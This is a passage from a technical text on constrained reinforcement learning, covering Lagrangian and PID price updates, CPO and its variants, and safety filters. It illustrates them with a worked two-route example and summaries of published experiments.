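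To simulate the loop at the fork, suppose the agent finds the best policy for the current price in every round and the program measures cost exactly. The step size is 1, the starting price is 0.1, and the limit is 0.25 visits. The agent takes the short route when the price is below 4 and the long route when it is above 4. The price rises by 0.75 after each round on the short route and falls by 0.25 after each round on the long route.

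| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.10 | 0.85 | 1.60 | 2.35 | 3.10 | 3.85 | 4.60 | 4.35 | 4.10 | 3.85 |
| Route | short | short | short | short | short | short | long | long | long | short |

Round 10 has the same price as round 6, so from then on the agent takes the short route in one round out of four. Over a full cycle, the average cost is 0.25 and the average return is 7, the best possible under the limit. But no single round has a policy with those averages. If the designer stops training after round 998, the agent always takes the short route, and its cost is four times the limit. If training stops after round 1,000, the agent always takes the long route, and its return is 6.

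A smaller step size keeps the price closer to 4, but the agent still switches between the two routes, because no price makes the quarter mixture strictly better than both.

### Why the price should move slowly

A neural network policy needs many updates to adjust to a new price, so it doesn't reach the best response in each round. Until it has adjusted, its cost is weak evidence of whether that price is right. If the price changes faster than the policy can adapt, each change is based on behaviour learned under older prices, and the price overshoots.

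Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observed such a delay in their monitoring problem, where a robot must spend a third of its time at each of two locations. At about iteration 382,000, the price for one location passed the value at which the robot should have switched, but the policy changed only at about iteration 390,000. The price kept growing in the meantime, so the temporary violation was larger than if the policy had responded at once.

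For a similar reason, standard convergence proofs assume that the price moves more slowly than the policy. But Stooke and colleagues note that the agent may then violate the constraint for many rounds before the price takes full effect. At the fork, reducing the price's step size from 1 to 0.1 keeps the agent on the short route for about 52 rounds instead of 6. In their experiments with simulated robots, raising the step size made the swings in cost smaller and shorter until they disappeared. But at high step sizes, the price jumped between extremes from one update to the next, which lowered the return. The best step size is therefore a compromise that depends on how quickly the policy learns.

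### Averaging the policies

Since the policies meet the limit on average, a designer can keep them all and pick one at random at the start of each episode. Return and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so the mixture's cost is the average of the policies' costs.

In the simulation, this mixture takes the short route in 45% of episodes after 20 rounds, 29% after 100 and 25.4% after 1,000. The share exceeds 25% because of the first five rounds. Without them, it is 25% over any whole number of cycles.

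Averaging the weights of two neural networks, however, doesn't average their behaviour, so the designer would have to store every network. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues call this impractical. Keeping a few dozen recent networks may be manageable, but every episode would still follow one of the original policies, and at the fork some of those policies always enter the forbidden state.

### PID control

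Stooke and colleagues treat the price update as a controller, like a thermostat holding a temperature. The ordinary update adds up all past violations, which engineers call integral control. The price keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit, so it is highest when it should already be falling.

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control adds two terms. With $\Delta_k=\hat J_{C,k}-d$ for the current violation and $I_k=\max(0,I_{k-1}+\Delta_k)$ for the running total, the price is

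$$\lambda_k=\max\left(0,\;K_P\Delta_k+K_I I_k+K_D\max(0,\hat J_{C,k}-\hat J_{C,k-1})\right).$$

The proportional term, with gain $K_P$, responds to the current violation. The derivative term, with gain $K_D$, raises the price when the cost is increasing, even if the cost is still below the limit. Setting both gains to zero recovers the ordinary method.

The effect is easiest to see at the fork if the agent learns gradually. Suppose the probability $p$ of the short route changes by $0.04\,(4-\lambda)$ per round, and $K_I=0.25$. If rounds are treated as continuous time, the excess cost $x=p-0.25$ follows the equation of a weight on a spring:

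$$\ddot x+0.04\,K_P\,\dot x+0.01\,x=0$$

The middle term acts as friction. Without proportional control there is none, so if $p$ starts at 0.45 and the integral term at 4, the cost swings between 0.05 and 0.45 forever, with a period of about 63 rounds. With $K_P=5$, the cost dips to about 0.22 and stays within 0.01 of the limit from about round 42 on. Stooke and colleagues derive the same kind of friction for general constrained optimisation problems. In some problems, the curvature of the objective and the constraint also provides friction, but the fork has none because return and cost are both linear in $p$.

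PID control doesn't help an agent that fully optimises in every round. With $K_P=K_I=1$, $K_D=0$ and the integral starting at 0.1, the agent switches to the long route after five rounds instead of six. It then settles into the same cycle, taking the short route in one round out of four. With or without PID control, it takes the short route in seven of the first twelve rounds.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, using PPO. The ordinary method produced cost swings or slow overshoots in most environments. In a task where a four-legged robot walks to a goal among hazards, adding a proportional term reduced the swings to noise level for any integral gain above $10^{-4}$, and returns stayed fairly high for gains below $10^{-1}$. In another task, the derivative term removed overshoot.

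If all rewards are ten times larger, the right price is ten times higher, and the gains have to grow in proportion. At the fork with rewards of 100 and 60, the ordinary method with unchanged gains would take the short route for 54 rounds instead of 6. To correct for reward scale, Stooke and colleagues also multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's size to the cost gradient's size. This made training nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

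*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) modifies the PID rule to address a different weakness. When the limit is tight and the first policy is unsafe, the running total of violations grows very fast, so the paper replaces it with a weighted average of recent violations. But once the cost is steady, this average equals the current violation $\Delta$, so the price is $(K_P+K_I)\Delta$ and stays above zero only if the cost stays above the limit. At the fork, with gains that add up to 20, the price reaches 4 only when the cost is 0.2 above the limit.

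### Evidence on the PID settings

The extra gains also need tuning, as *CSPO* (2026) notes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of how much these gains matter. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, they varied only the derivative gain in CarPush and CarButton, two simulated driving tasks, using PPO.

| Task | Derivative gain | Share of training above the limit | Average cost |
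|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush | 1 | 50.6% | 35 |
| CarPush | 0.1 | 66.0% | 47 |
| CarPush | 0.01 | 67.3% | 35 |
| CarPush | 0.001 | 99.8% | 121 |
| CarButton | 1 | 99.9% | 114 |
| CarButton | 0.1 | 99.8% | 68 |
| CarButton | 0.01 | 99.9% | 90 |

In CarPush, the smallest gain was clearly the worst, but the average cost didn't fall steadily as the gain increased. In CarButton, the agent exceeded the limit for nearly all of training at every setting. The average reward was between −2.3 and 0.2 in all seven runs, so the table provides little evidence about how PID control performs in tasks the agent learns well.

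The paper proposes a rival method that starts with a relaxed limit and gradually tightens it to the real one, while estimating and cancelling disturbances. This reduces the price's overshoot, but by design it allows violations early in training. In the paper's main comparison, PID control spent a smaller share of training above the limit than the ordinary method in seven of eight cases. In CarButton with a different base algorithm, PID control increased that share from 56% to 85%.

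*Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a competing method, reports no significant difference between PID control and the ordinary method, even after a lot of tuning. In one driving task, PID control had a lower average cost (13.7 versus 16.7), but the cost exceeded in only 1% of episodes was higher (83 versus 64).

The theory of damping is sound, and the robot experiments show that it can work. But these later results suggest that a designer should expect to tune the gains for each task.

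### Augmented Lagrangians

An augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty, with a weight $\rho$, to the price. For a single cost, the policy maximises

$$J(\pi)-\frac{1}{2\rho}\left(\max\{0,\;\lambda+\rho\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\}^2-\lambda^2\right),$$

and the new price is then $\max\{0,\lambda+\rho(J_C-d)\}$, the same as in the ordinary method with step size $\rho$.

At the fork, the quadratic term penalizes each extra visit more than the last. The objective is highest where $4=\lambda+\rho\,(p-0.25)$, which gives $p=0.25+(4-\lambda)/\rho$, or the nearest probability between 0 and 1. With $\rho=1$ and a starting price of 0.1, the agent always takes the short route in the first five rounds, then takes it 40% of the time in round 6. From round 7 on, it takes the short route 25% of the time and the price stays at 4. With $\rho=4$, training settles in the third round. Unlike the ordinary method, this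 method produces a single policy that meets the limit and earns 7.

The quadratic penalty in an augmented Lagrangian depends on the average cost over all episodes, so it isn't a sum of rewards for individual steps. The program has to recompute the effective price, $\lambda+\rho(J_C-d)$, from noisy cost estimates as the policy changes within a round. Stooke and colleagues add that if the constraint is curved, the quadratic term may weaken the damping in some directions, a problem proportional control avoids. *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (2026) treats augmented Lagrangians and PID control as one family of feedback rules.

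### Carrying the price in the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the price to the state so that the policy can keep switching between behaviors after training. During training, they sample states and prices at random and do not update the prices. Once the agent is in use, the program adjusts the price according to the measured results, so the price reflects how far the agent has fallen short of its requirements. The policy responds immediately because it has already learned what to do at each price.

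At the fork, the trained policy takes the short route whenever the price is below 4. If the price starts at 0.1, the agent takes the short route in its first six rounds of operation and then in one round out of four. If it starts at 4.6, the agent takes the long route in its first three rounds, and the running average of violations per round never exceeds 0.25. This approach requires a rough idea of the right price and a violation detector that keeps working after training.

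In a simulated test of the method, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement. An ordinary Lagrangian method could also keep training during operation, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that estimating the policy update online is difficult.

### A separate price for each state

With a single price, every violation carries the same penalty wherever it occurs. Suppose half of all episodes start at the usual fork and half at another fork, where the short route earns 20 and the long route 6. Each fork has its own limit of 0.25 visits. At any price between 4 and 14, the agent always takes the long route at the usual fork and the short route at the other. To get the best return within both limits, the designer needs a price of 4 at the usual fork and 14 at the other, and some way of producing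 the right mixture of routes at each.

When there are too many states to list, a neural network can output the price for each one. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why such networks are even less stable than a single price. Changing the price of a dangerous state also changes the prices of similar states nearby, some of which are safe. Once the policy avoids a dangerous state, the network gets little data from it and may lose the high price it had learned, so the agent goes back.

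Their solution adds a quadratic penalty and trains the network to predict a target price for each state, $\max\{0,\lambda(s)+\rho F(s)\}$, where $\lambda(s)$ is the current price and the constraint holds in state $s$ if $F(s)\le0$. They prove that the prices converge under what they describe as standard assumptions. If $F$ is the expected discounted number of future violations, which is never negative, the target is never below the current price, so a price mistakenly set too high would stay too high. If $F$ were instead negative in states that satisfy the constraint by a margin, the price could come down again.

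### Proofs about averages

The guarantee for averages follows almost directly from the price update. Since the price can't fall below zero, $\lambda_{k+1}\ge\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)$. Adding this up over $K$ rounds gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(J_C(\pi_k)-d\right)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_{K+1}-\lambda_1}{\eta K}.$$

If the price stays bounded, the average violation shrinks towards zero as $K$ grows. At the fork, the price never exceeds 4.6, so the total excess is at most 4.5 visits. In 1,000 rounds, the agent takes the short route 254 times, 4 more than the limit of 250.

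Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average meets the constraints with probability 1, and that the average return is at most $\eta B^2/2$ below the best possible, where $B$ bounds how far a single step's reward or cost can be from its limit. They assume that some policy meets every limit with a margin, the estimates from each round are unbiased, and each policy is the best one for its price. With $B=0.75$ and $\eta=1$, the bound on the lost return at the fork is 0.28, though the actual long-run loss is zero. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any single policy is close to optimal.

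### Proofs about the last policy

Most designers want to deploy a single policy. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, stabilise training by rewarding the policy for randomness and pulling the price towards zero. Both terms have a weight $\tau$. The price update becomes

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\left[(1-\eta\tau)\lambda_k+\eta\,(\hat J_C-d)\right]_0^{\lambda_{\max}},$$

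where the brackets keep the price between 0 and a maximum. When the price stops changing, $J_C-d=\tau\lambda$, so the final policy is slightly over the limit. At the fork with $\tau=0.01$, it takes the short route about 29% of the time. A designer can compensate by training with a stricter limit or a smaller $\tau$.

Tran and colleagues need roughly $\varepsilon^{-6}$ episodes to get the final policy's return and cost within $\varepsilon$ of their targets, compared with $\varepsilon^{-14}$ in an earlier analysis of the same setting. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is a million episodes instead of 100 trillion, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. These figures apply to problems with few states. The paper extends the analysis to larger problems, provided that a compact policy can represent the updates closely and the estimates of future rewards and costs are reliable. It also assumes that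 some policy meets every limit with a margin, which is impossible under a total ban.

Yu and colleagues prove that training converges when the price instead responds smoothly to the current cost. They assume a finite number of states, a bonus for randomness, and a positive probability of starting in every state. Their main condition is that the policy's sensitivity to the price, multiplied by the price's sensitivity to the policy, is below 1. A weaker price response makes this condition easier to satisfy but gives a looser bound on the final violation. The policy is exactly optimal only if the designer sets one parameter using the optimal price, which is usually unknown.

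Neither proof covers PPO-Lagrangian as people normally run it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues note that PID control also lacks theoretical guarantees.

### Counting violations without cancellation

A bound on average cost lets a safe episode cancel an unsafe one. A stricter measure adds up only the violations:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\left(0,\;J_C(\pi_k)-d\right)$$

At the fork, each round on the short route adds 0.75 to the total without cancellation, and each round on the long route adds nothing. After 1,000 rounds, this total is 190.5, while the total with cancellation is 4. The total without cancellation keeps growing by an average of about 0.19 per round, however long training continues.

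Convergence of the last policy can prevent this. Suppose a designer uses Tran and colleagues' method for about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ episodes and then keeps the final policy, whose violation is at most $\varepsilon$. Over $K$ episodes, the total violation is at most of the order of

$$\varepsilon^{-6}+\varepsilon K,$$

which is smallest when $\varepsilon$ is about $K^{-1/7}$. The total then grows like $K^{6/7}$, so the average violation per episode tends to zero even without cancellation. The same calculation applies to lost return. It relies on all the assumptions behind the convergence result, including the margin.

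The bound is weak in practice. Over a million episodes, it is about 139,000 ignoring constant factors, or an average of 0.14 per episode. It also allows large violations early on, so it doesn't guarantee safety during training.

### When training goes wrong

A designer usually has little information beyond plots of the price, the cost and the return. The table lists likely causes of the patterns in these plots, based partly on the tuning advice in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for constrained methods.

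| Symptom | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The price keeps climbing | No policy can meet the limit; the cost estimate misses the harmful action; the rewards are large, so the right price is too | Train on cost alone to find the lowest achievable cost; compare predicted with measured cost; rescale the rewards |
| The cost swings | The price moves too fast or too slowly for the policy; the proportional or derivative gain is too high; each cost estimate uses too few episodes | Change the step size; lower the gains; use more episodes per round |
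| The policy stops acting | The starting price is too high; the price overshot after a long violation | Start lower; cap the price; loosen a limit close to zero |

A tight limit makes overshooting worse, because the price falls much more slowly than it rises. With a limit of 0.01 at the fork and a step size of 1, the price rises by 0.99 after a round on the short route and falls by 0.01 after a round on the long route. If the price overshoots by 1, it takes 100 rounds on the long route to fall back.

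With a limit of zero, the price can never fall. Suppose the agent slips into the forbidden state on 1% of its long trips, as in the earlier example where a penalty above 600 keeps it at home. The price then rises by an average of 0.01 per round and passes 600 after about 60,000 rounds. After that the agent stays at home permanently, because with no further violations the price stays above 600. A limit of 0.02 would prevent this, because the long route's violation rate is only 0.01.

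## Limiting each change to the policy

An adjustable penalty rises only after the agent has exceeded the cost limit, so some policies used during training will exceed it. Constrained policy optimization (CPO; Achiam et al., 2017) predicts a new policy's cost before the agent uses it and looks for an update whose predicted cost is within the limit. The prediction is reliable only for policies close to the current one, so CPO also keeps each update within a trust region, a limit on the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one.

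### Predicting the cost of a nearby policy

The identity in the first section that gives the exact gain in return from switching policies also gives the exact change in cost. But it averages over the states that the new policy $\pi'$ visits, so evaluating it would require running $\pi'$. CPO averages over the states that the current policy visits instead, because it already has data on those. Achiam and colleagues call the resulting estimate a surrogate.

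The surrogate is slightly wrong because changing the policy also changes how often the agent reaches each state. Suppose an agent enters a forbidden state only if it takes a risky turn at two junctions in a row, and it currently takes each risky turn with probability 0.4. Its cost, the probability of entering the forbidden state, is 0.16. If an update raises both turn probabilities to 0.47, the true cost is 0.2209, but the surrogate gives 0.216. The error of 0.0049 is the product of the two changes, $0.07\times0.07$, so it shrinks much faster than the update does.

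Achiam and colleagues bound this error for any environment. Let $\varepsilon_C$ be the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign. Using the wrong states distorts the average by at most $\varepsilon_C$ times the total shift in the time spent in each state. That shift is at most $\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}$ times the average total variation distance between the two policies, and total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. If the surrogate cost is within the limit $d$ and the average KL divergence is at most $\delta$, it follows that

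$$J_C(\pi')\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The horizon factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears twice because costs add up over the episode and because small differences in behaviour can make the two policies' trajectories diverge. The same expression, with reward advantages in place of cost advantages, limits how far the return can fall in one update from a feasible policy.

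### Computing an update

Ideally, each update would maximise the average reward advantage while keeping the surrogate cost at most $d$ and the average KL divergence at most $\delta$. Solving that problem exactly is impractical for a neural network, so CPO solves a simpler problem to find the change $x$ in the network's parameters.

1. The agent follows the current policy for a batch of episodes. The program estimates the excess cost $c=J_C(\pi_k)-d$, the gradients $g$ and $b$ of the surrogate return and cost, and a matrix $H$ that describes how fast the KL divergence grows in each direction.
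2. It replaces return and cost with linear approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one:
$$\max_x\;g^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^\top x\le0,\quad \tfrac12x^\top Hx\le\delta$$
3. It computes the solution, $x=\frac1\alpha H^{-1}(g-\lambda b)$, where $\alpha$ is a price on KL divergence and $\lambda$ a price on cost.
4. It checks the new policy's surrogate cost and KL divergence on the batch, and shrinks the step until both are within bounds. This is the line search.
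5. If no step inside the trust region can bring the surrogate cost under the limit, the program ignores the reward and takes the largest step that reduces cost, $x=-\sqrt{2\delta/(b^\top H^{-1}b)}\;H^{-1}b$, again followed by a line search. This is the recovery step.

With 10,000 parameters, $H$ has 100 million entries, so the program approximates $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ with the conjugate gradient method instead of inverting $H$. The method needs only products of $H$ with vectors.

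The price $\lambda$ in the third step plays the same role as in Lagrangian training, but CPO works it out afresh for every update. With one constraint there is a formula:

$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\;\frac{g^\top H^{-1}b+\alpha c}{b^\top H^{-1}b}\right)$$

In the invented two-route problem, the surrogate is exact because the agent makes only one decision per episode. Suppose the agent starts by taking the short route 5% of the time, and the program solves each update exactly with a KL radius of 0.01. The share rises to 8%, 13%, 17% and 23% over the first four updates, then reaches the 25% limit on the fifth. It stays there, with a return of 7, and no policy along the way exceeds the limit. The formula gives the correct Lagrange multiplier of 4 as soon as the limit binds, whereas the ordinary multiplier update in the previous section took six rounds to pass 4 and never settled.

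An agent that starts by taking each route with probability 0.5 is 0.25 over the limit, which is too far for one update to correct. Three recovery steps reduce its share of short routes to 43%, 36% and then 29%, and the next ordinary update brings it to 25%. An agent that starts by always taking the long route never changes its policy, because any policy that sometimes took the short route would have an infinite KL divergence from the current one.

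### How much the guarantee is worth

With a KL radius of 0.01, a discount factor of 0.99 and a largest cost advantage of 1, the worst-case bound allows the discounted cost to exceed its limit by $\sqrt{0.02}\times0.99/0.0001\approx1{,}400$. But if each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100 under any policy, so the bound provides no useful guarantee. Reducing the allowed excess to 1 would take a radius of about $5\times10^{-9}$, which is about two million times smaller.

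Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that counts the worst-case error against the limit, so a policy that starts out feasible always stays feasible. They don't use it, because its steps would be too small to be practical.

The bound still shows how the excess depends on the radius and the horizon. Cutting the radius to a quarter halves the allowed excess, and a shorter horizon reduces it a great deal. At a discount factor of 0.8, the allowed excess is 2.8 and the highest possible cost is 5, so the bound is informative. For long horizons, the better reason to expect small violations is that the surrogate's error is second-order, as at the two junctions. This argument applies to typical environments and is not a guarantee.

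The theorem also assumes exact advantages and an exact solution. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, attribute errors in the practical version of CPO to sampling, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the conjugate gradient method. They add that CPO's recovery from the resulting constraint violations may not always work well.

Sampling error alone can push a policy over the limit at the fork. With 100 episodes per batch, the measured cost of a policy at the limit has a standard error of about 0.043. If the measurement is 0.04 too low, the next policy will be 0.04 over the limit. Measurements are too low about half the time, so roughly half of the policies exceed 0.25. A designer can train with a limit of about 0.16, two standard errors lower, and accept a return of 6.65 instead of 7.

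### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots. In the Circle task, the agent earned reward for running around a wide circle but incurred a cost of 1 for each step outside a strip much narrower than the circle. In the Gather task, it earned a reward of 10 for each apple it collected and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb. A point mass and a four-legged robot did both tasks, and a humanoid did only Circle. The cost limits were between 0.1 and 10, and each update used 50,000 or 100,000 steps of experience.

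The main baseline was a Lagrangian method with the same trust region and a penalty weight that started at zero. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five settings, and almost exactly at the limit with the point mass. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. With the four-legged robot in Circle, its cost spiked around iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the penalty weight was too low for the new behaviour. In the point-mass tasks, starting the weight at 1,000 prevented violations but could substantially lower the return.

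Fixed penalties were hard to set. For the four-legged robot in Circle, a penalty coefficient of 1 produced a policy with huge costs, and a coefficient of 5 produced one that never learned to earn reward.

In every setting except the point mass in Gather, the program padded each step's cost by adding the estimated probability of entering a forbidden state within the next 5 or 20 steps. The main graphs show this padded cost because CPO was constraining it. In a separate comparison of the true costs, the padding made up for almost all of CPO's approximation errors, and CPO nearly met the limit without it. The researchers also had to tune how they estimated the cost advantages for the larger robots, because the program otherwise overestimated the cost gradient and took unsafe steps.

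These experiments are good evidence that CPO keeps costs closer to the limit than a simple Lagrangian method does. The theorem explains little of this result, because at the discount factor of 0.995 used here, and with a largest cost advantage of 1, its worst-case bound allows costs to exceed the limit by about 5,600.

### Projection

When the current policy exceeds the cost limit, CPO's update may have no solution. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2020) introduces PCPO, which avoids this by splitting the update into two steps. PCPO first takes a full trust region step to increase reward, ignoring the cost. It then moves to the closest policy whose surrogate cost is within the limit, with closeness measured by either KL divergence or ordinary distance between parameters.

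If the old policy chooses a route at the fork by coin flip, the reward step raises the share of short routes to 57% and the projection lowers it to 25%. This one update makes a change that takes CPO four updates. But the new policy is 0.13 nats from the old one, 13 times the radius, and the old data are less informative about a policy that far away. The worst-case bound of Yang and colleagues reflects this, because it grows with the size of the violation. At the fork, the bound is about 3.7 times as large when the update starts from a coin flip as when it starts from a feasible policy.

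Yang and colleagues report that PCPO had 3.5 times fewer constraint violations and about 15% more reward than earlier methods across two robot tasks and two traffic-management tasks. But Zhang and colleagues point out that PCPO doesn't consistently beat CPO in those results. *CSPO*, a 2026 paper that compares twelve constrained methods, reports that PCPO's return was 12% to 43% below CPO's in simulated Ant, Humanoid, Hopper and PointGoal tasks.

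### First-order updates

FOCOPS, a method by Zhang and colleagues, removes the approximations instead. It first finds the best new policy, whether or not the network can represent it. This policy is given by the earlier formula for combining a prior with a penalty on cost, with the current policy as the prior and advantages in place of reward and cost. The program then trains the network to imitate the new policy with ordinary gradient steps, skipping states where the network's policy has already changed too much. This needs no matrix $H$, and only the sampling error remains.

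In theory, the formula's two weights, $\alpha$ on KL divergence and $\lambda$ on cost, come from an optimisation problem, but solving it is impractical. Zhang and colleagues instead keep $\alpha$ fixed and adjust $\lambda$ according to the measured violation, as in Lagrangian training. In practice, this makes FOCOPS close to PPO-Lagrangian, and it cannot immediately work out the right weight on cost, as CPO can. At the fork, its share of short routes would oscillate around 25%.

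"First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space" compared its method, FOCOPS, with CPO and two Lagrangian methods on eight tasks, with ten runs of each. In six tasks, a robot had to move under a speed limit, set at half the speed of an unconstrained agent. The other two were Circle tasks. FOCOPS earned more reward than CPO in all eight, from 10% more with the simulated HalfCheetah to about 2.5 times as much with the four-legged robot in Circle. Its final cost was slightly over the limit in two tasks. CPO met the limit in all eight, but its cost was up to 21% below the limit, which may explain part of its lower reward. The Lagrangian method with a trust region earned more than CPO in seven tasks, but finished over the limit in five of the eight.

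*CSPO* reported the opposite ranking, with FOCOPS getting a lower return and a higher cost than CPO in Humanoid, CarGoal and PointGoal. The two papers used different tasks, limits and code, so neither result shows which method is better in general.

### Trust regions that stop at the limit

In CPO, the shape of the trust region doesn't depend on the limit, and a separate constraint excludes part of it. C-TRPO, a 2025 method by Milosevic and colleagues, instead builds the limit into the measure of distance between policies, adding a barrier term to the divergence so that the trust region contains only safe policies.

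A simple barrier defines the distance from an old margin $m$ below the limit to a new margin $m'$ as $m'/m-1-\ln(m'/m)$, which grows without bound as $m'$ approaches zero. With a radius of 0.01, an update can use up at most about 13.5% of the remaining margin. An agent at the fork that starts by taking the short route 5% of the time then approaches 25% but never reaches it. The program still has to estimate the margin from samples, so a real policy can end up over the limit.

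### Corrections that depend on the slope

*CSPO*, constraint-sensitive policy optimization, returns to an adjustable penalty weight (a Lagrange multiplier) and adds a correction when the policy is over the limit. The shortest step back to the limit has length $c/\lVert b\rVert$, the excess cost divided by the size of the cost gradient. With an excess of 5, the step is 0.5 where the gradient has size 10 and 5 where it has size 1. The method therefore raises the penalty weight by an amount proportional to $c/\lVert b\rVert^2$, so for the same excess, the correction is stronger where cost changes more slowly.

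The experiments covered nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five runs per method. The table gives return, with cost in brackets, for seven of the tasks. Both are averaged over the middle half of the results from the last 100 rounds.

| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,056 (19.6) | 3,043 (18.0) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,232 (24.5) |
| Humanoid | 6,213 (18.3) | 5,451 (15.9) | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,497 (18.0) |
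| Hopper | 1,639 (28.1) | 1,597 (23.2) | 607 (22.6) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| CarButton | 0.85 (33.3) | 0.65 (34.8) | 0.52 (25.8) | 0.70 (23.4) |
| CarGoal | 26.7 (27.4) | 23.1 (28.3) | 27.7 (26.8) | 27.1 (24.0) |
| PointButton | 7.0 (25.0) | 6.5 (28.9) | 9.1 (24.1) | 10.2 (24.4) |
| PointGoal | 22.6 (26.9) | 19.3 (24.8) | 21.8 (22.0) | 23.8 (23.7) |

CPO finished over the limit in four of the seven tasks. It earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian only in Hopper, CarButton and PointGoal, and it exceeded the limit in all three. C-TRPO exceeded the limit in three tasks despite its barrier. CSPO stayed under the limit in all seven, but its inventors ran the comparison and used different correction strengths for the walking and the navigation tasks. In HalfCheetah, which the table omits, C-TRPO and FOCOPS met the limit and earned about 40% more reward than CSPO.

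### Limiting the worst episodes

Tangri and Calliess apply CPO's trust region to the Cantelli constraint, their limit on the probability of a costly episode. CPO's surrogates work only for sums over steps, and the variance in this constraint isn't one. Tangri and Calliess therefore add $y_t$, the total cost before step $t$, to the state and assign each step a cost of $c_t^2+2y_tc_t$. These new costs add up to the square of the episode's total cost. For example, two visits with an original cost of 1 each have new costs of 1 and 3, which sum to 4. Tangri and Calliess also extend CPO's worst-case bound to this constraint, and the extended bound has the same weakness at long horizons.

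The method with the Cantelli constraint was compared with CPO in three environments, with 2% of episodes allowed to exceed a cost limit. CPO used an indicator cost of 1 for each episode over the limit. At a 2% violation rate, a batch of 100 episodes contains about two such episodes, so CPO's cost gradient depends on very little data. The Cantelli constraint uses the costs of all the episodes.

| Environment | CPO: episodes over the limit | CPO: return | Cantelli: episodes over the limit | Cantelli: return |
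|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 3.0% | 203 | 0.2% | 81 |
| PointGoal | 6.0% | 12.1 | 1.1% | 4.0 |
| IcyLake | 4.1% | 0.96 | 1.6% | 0.67 |

Over 30 runs in each environment, the Cantelli method met the 2% target in 87% to 100% of runs, while CPO met it in at most 7%. The Cantelli method's return was 30% to 67% lower than CPO's. In EcoAnt and PointGoal, every run of the Cantelli method ended up violating the Cantelli constraint, but the share of costly episodes stayed low on average because the inequality is so conservative.

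### Improving return and safety in one step

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) replaces the cost limit with a learned risk score that is higher when violations are more severe or come sooner. Each update starts from two gradients, one that raises the return and one that lowers the risk. If they conflict, the algorithm removes from each the part that opposes the other and combines what remains. Hao and colleagues prove that such an update both raises the return and lowers the risk if the gradients are exact and the step is small enough.

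This works only when some change to the policy both raises return and lowers risk. At the fork, taking the short route more often always raises both return and risk, so the two gradients are exactly opposed and removing the conflicting part leaves nothing. The method then follows the risk gradient alone, and the agent ends up on the long route with a return of 6. It therefore suits designers who want as little risk as possible, not those who can accept a set amount of it. In a simulated emergency-braking task, Hao and colleagues report no violations from any state they tested and a return within 1.05% of the optimum on average.

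### Choosing between CPO and an adjustable price

CPO makes most sense when policies need to satisfy the constraint during training and the designer already has a feasible policy to start from. It also needs large batches, because errors in the measured cost directly affect the next policy. The designer doesn't have to choose a starting value or step size for the Lagrange multiplier, and CPO can settle on a single policy whose cost is at the limit.

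If training takes place in a simulator and only the final policy matters, an adjustable penalty for violating the constraint is usually the better first choice. It works with ordinary gradient steps, scales more easily to large networks, and has often achieved higher reward than CPO in later comparisons.

Neither approach suits a total ban well, as the earlier Safety Gym experiment illustrates. With a limit of zero, any measured visit to a forbidden state puts CPO over the limit. When no small update can remove the predicted cost, it takes a recovery step and learns nothing about the task from that batch.

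## Enforcing the rule in every episode

Training with an adjustable penalty or a trust region controls only the average across episodes, so a single episode can still exceed the limit. To enforce the limit in every episode, designers usually add a safety filter, a component outside the policy that checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces those that lead to forbidden states. For most machines, it isn't enough to check whether the next state is forbidden, because by then it is too late to avoid it.

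### The point of no return

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². Stopping from speed $v$ with braking $b$ takes $v^2/(2b)$ metres, so the robot needs 2 m. If it is still moving at 2 m/s when it is 1.5 m from the wall, it hasn't touched anything yet, but it will hit the wall at 1 m/s even with full braking. The filter therefore has to ban every combination of distance $x$ and speed $v$ with $x<v^2/(2b)$. The robot may come within 0.5 m of the wall at 1 m/s, but has to stay at least 8 m away at 4 m/s.

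Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define the safe set $\Omega^*$ as the largest set of permitted states that some policy can stay inside forever. Outside it, the agent can't be sure of avoiding a forbidden state, whatever it does. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in the safe set:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)=\{a:\ s'\in\Omega^*\ \text{for every possible next state}\ s'\}$$

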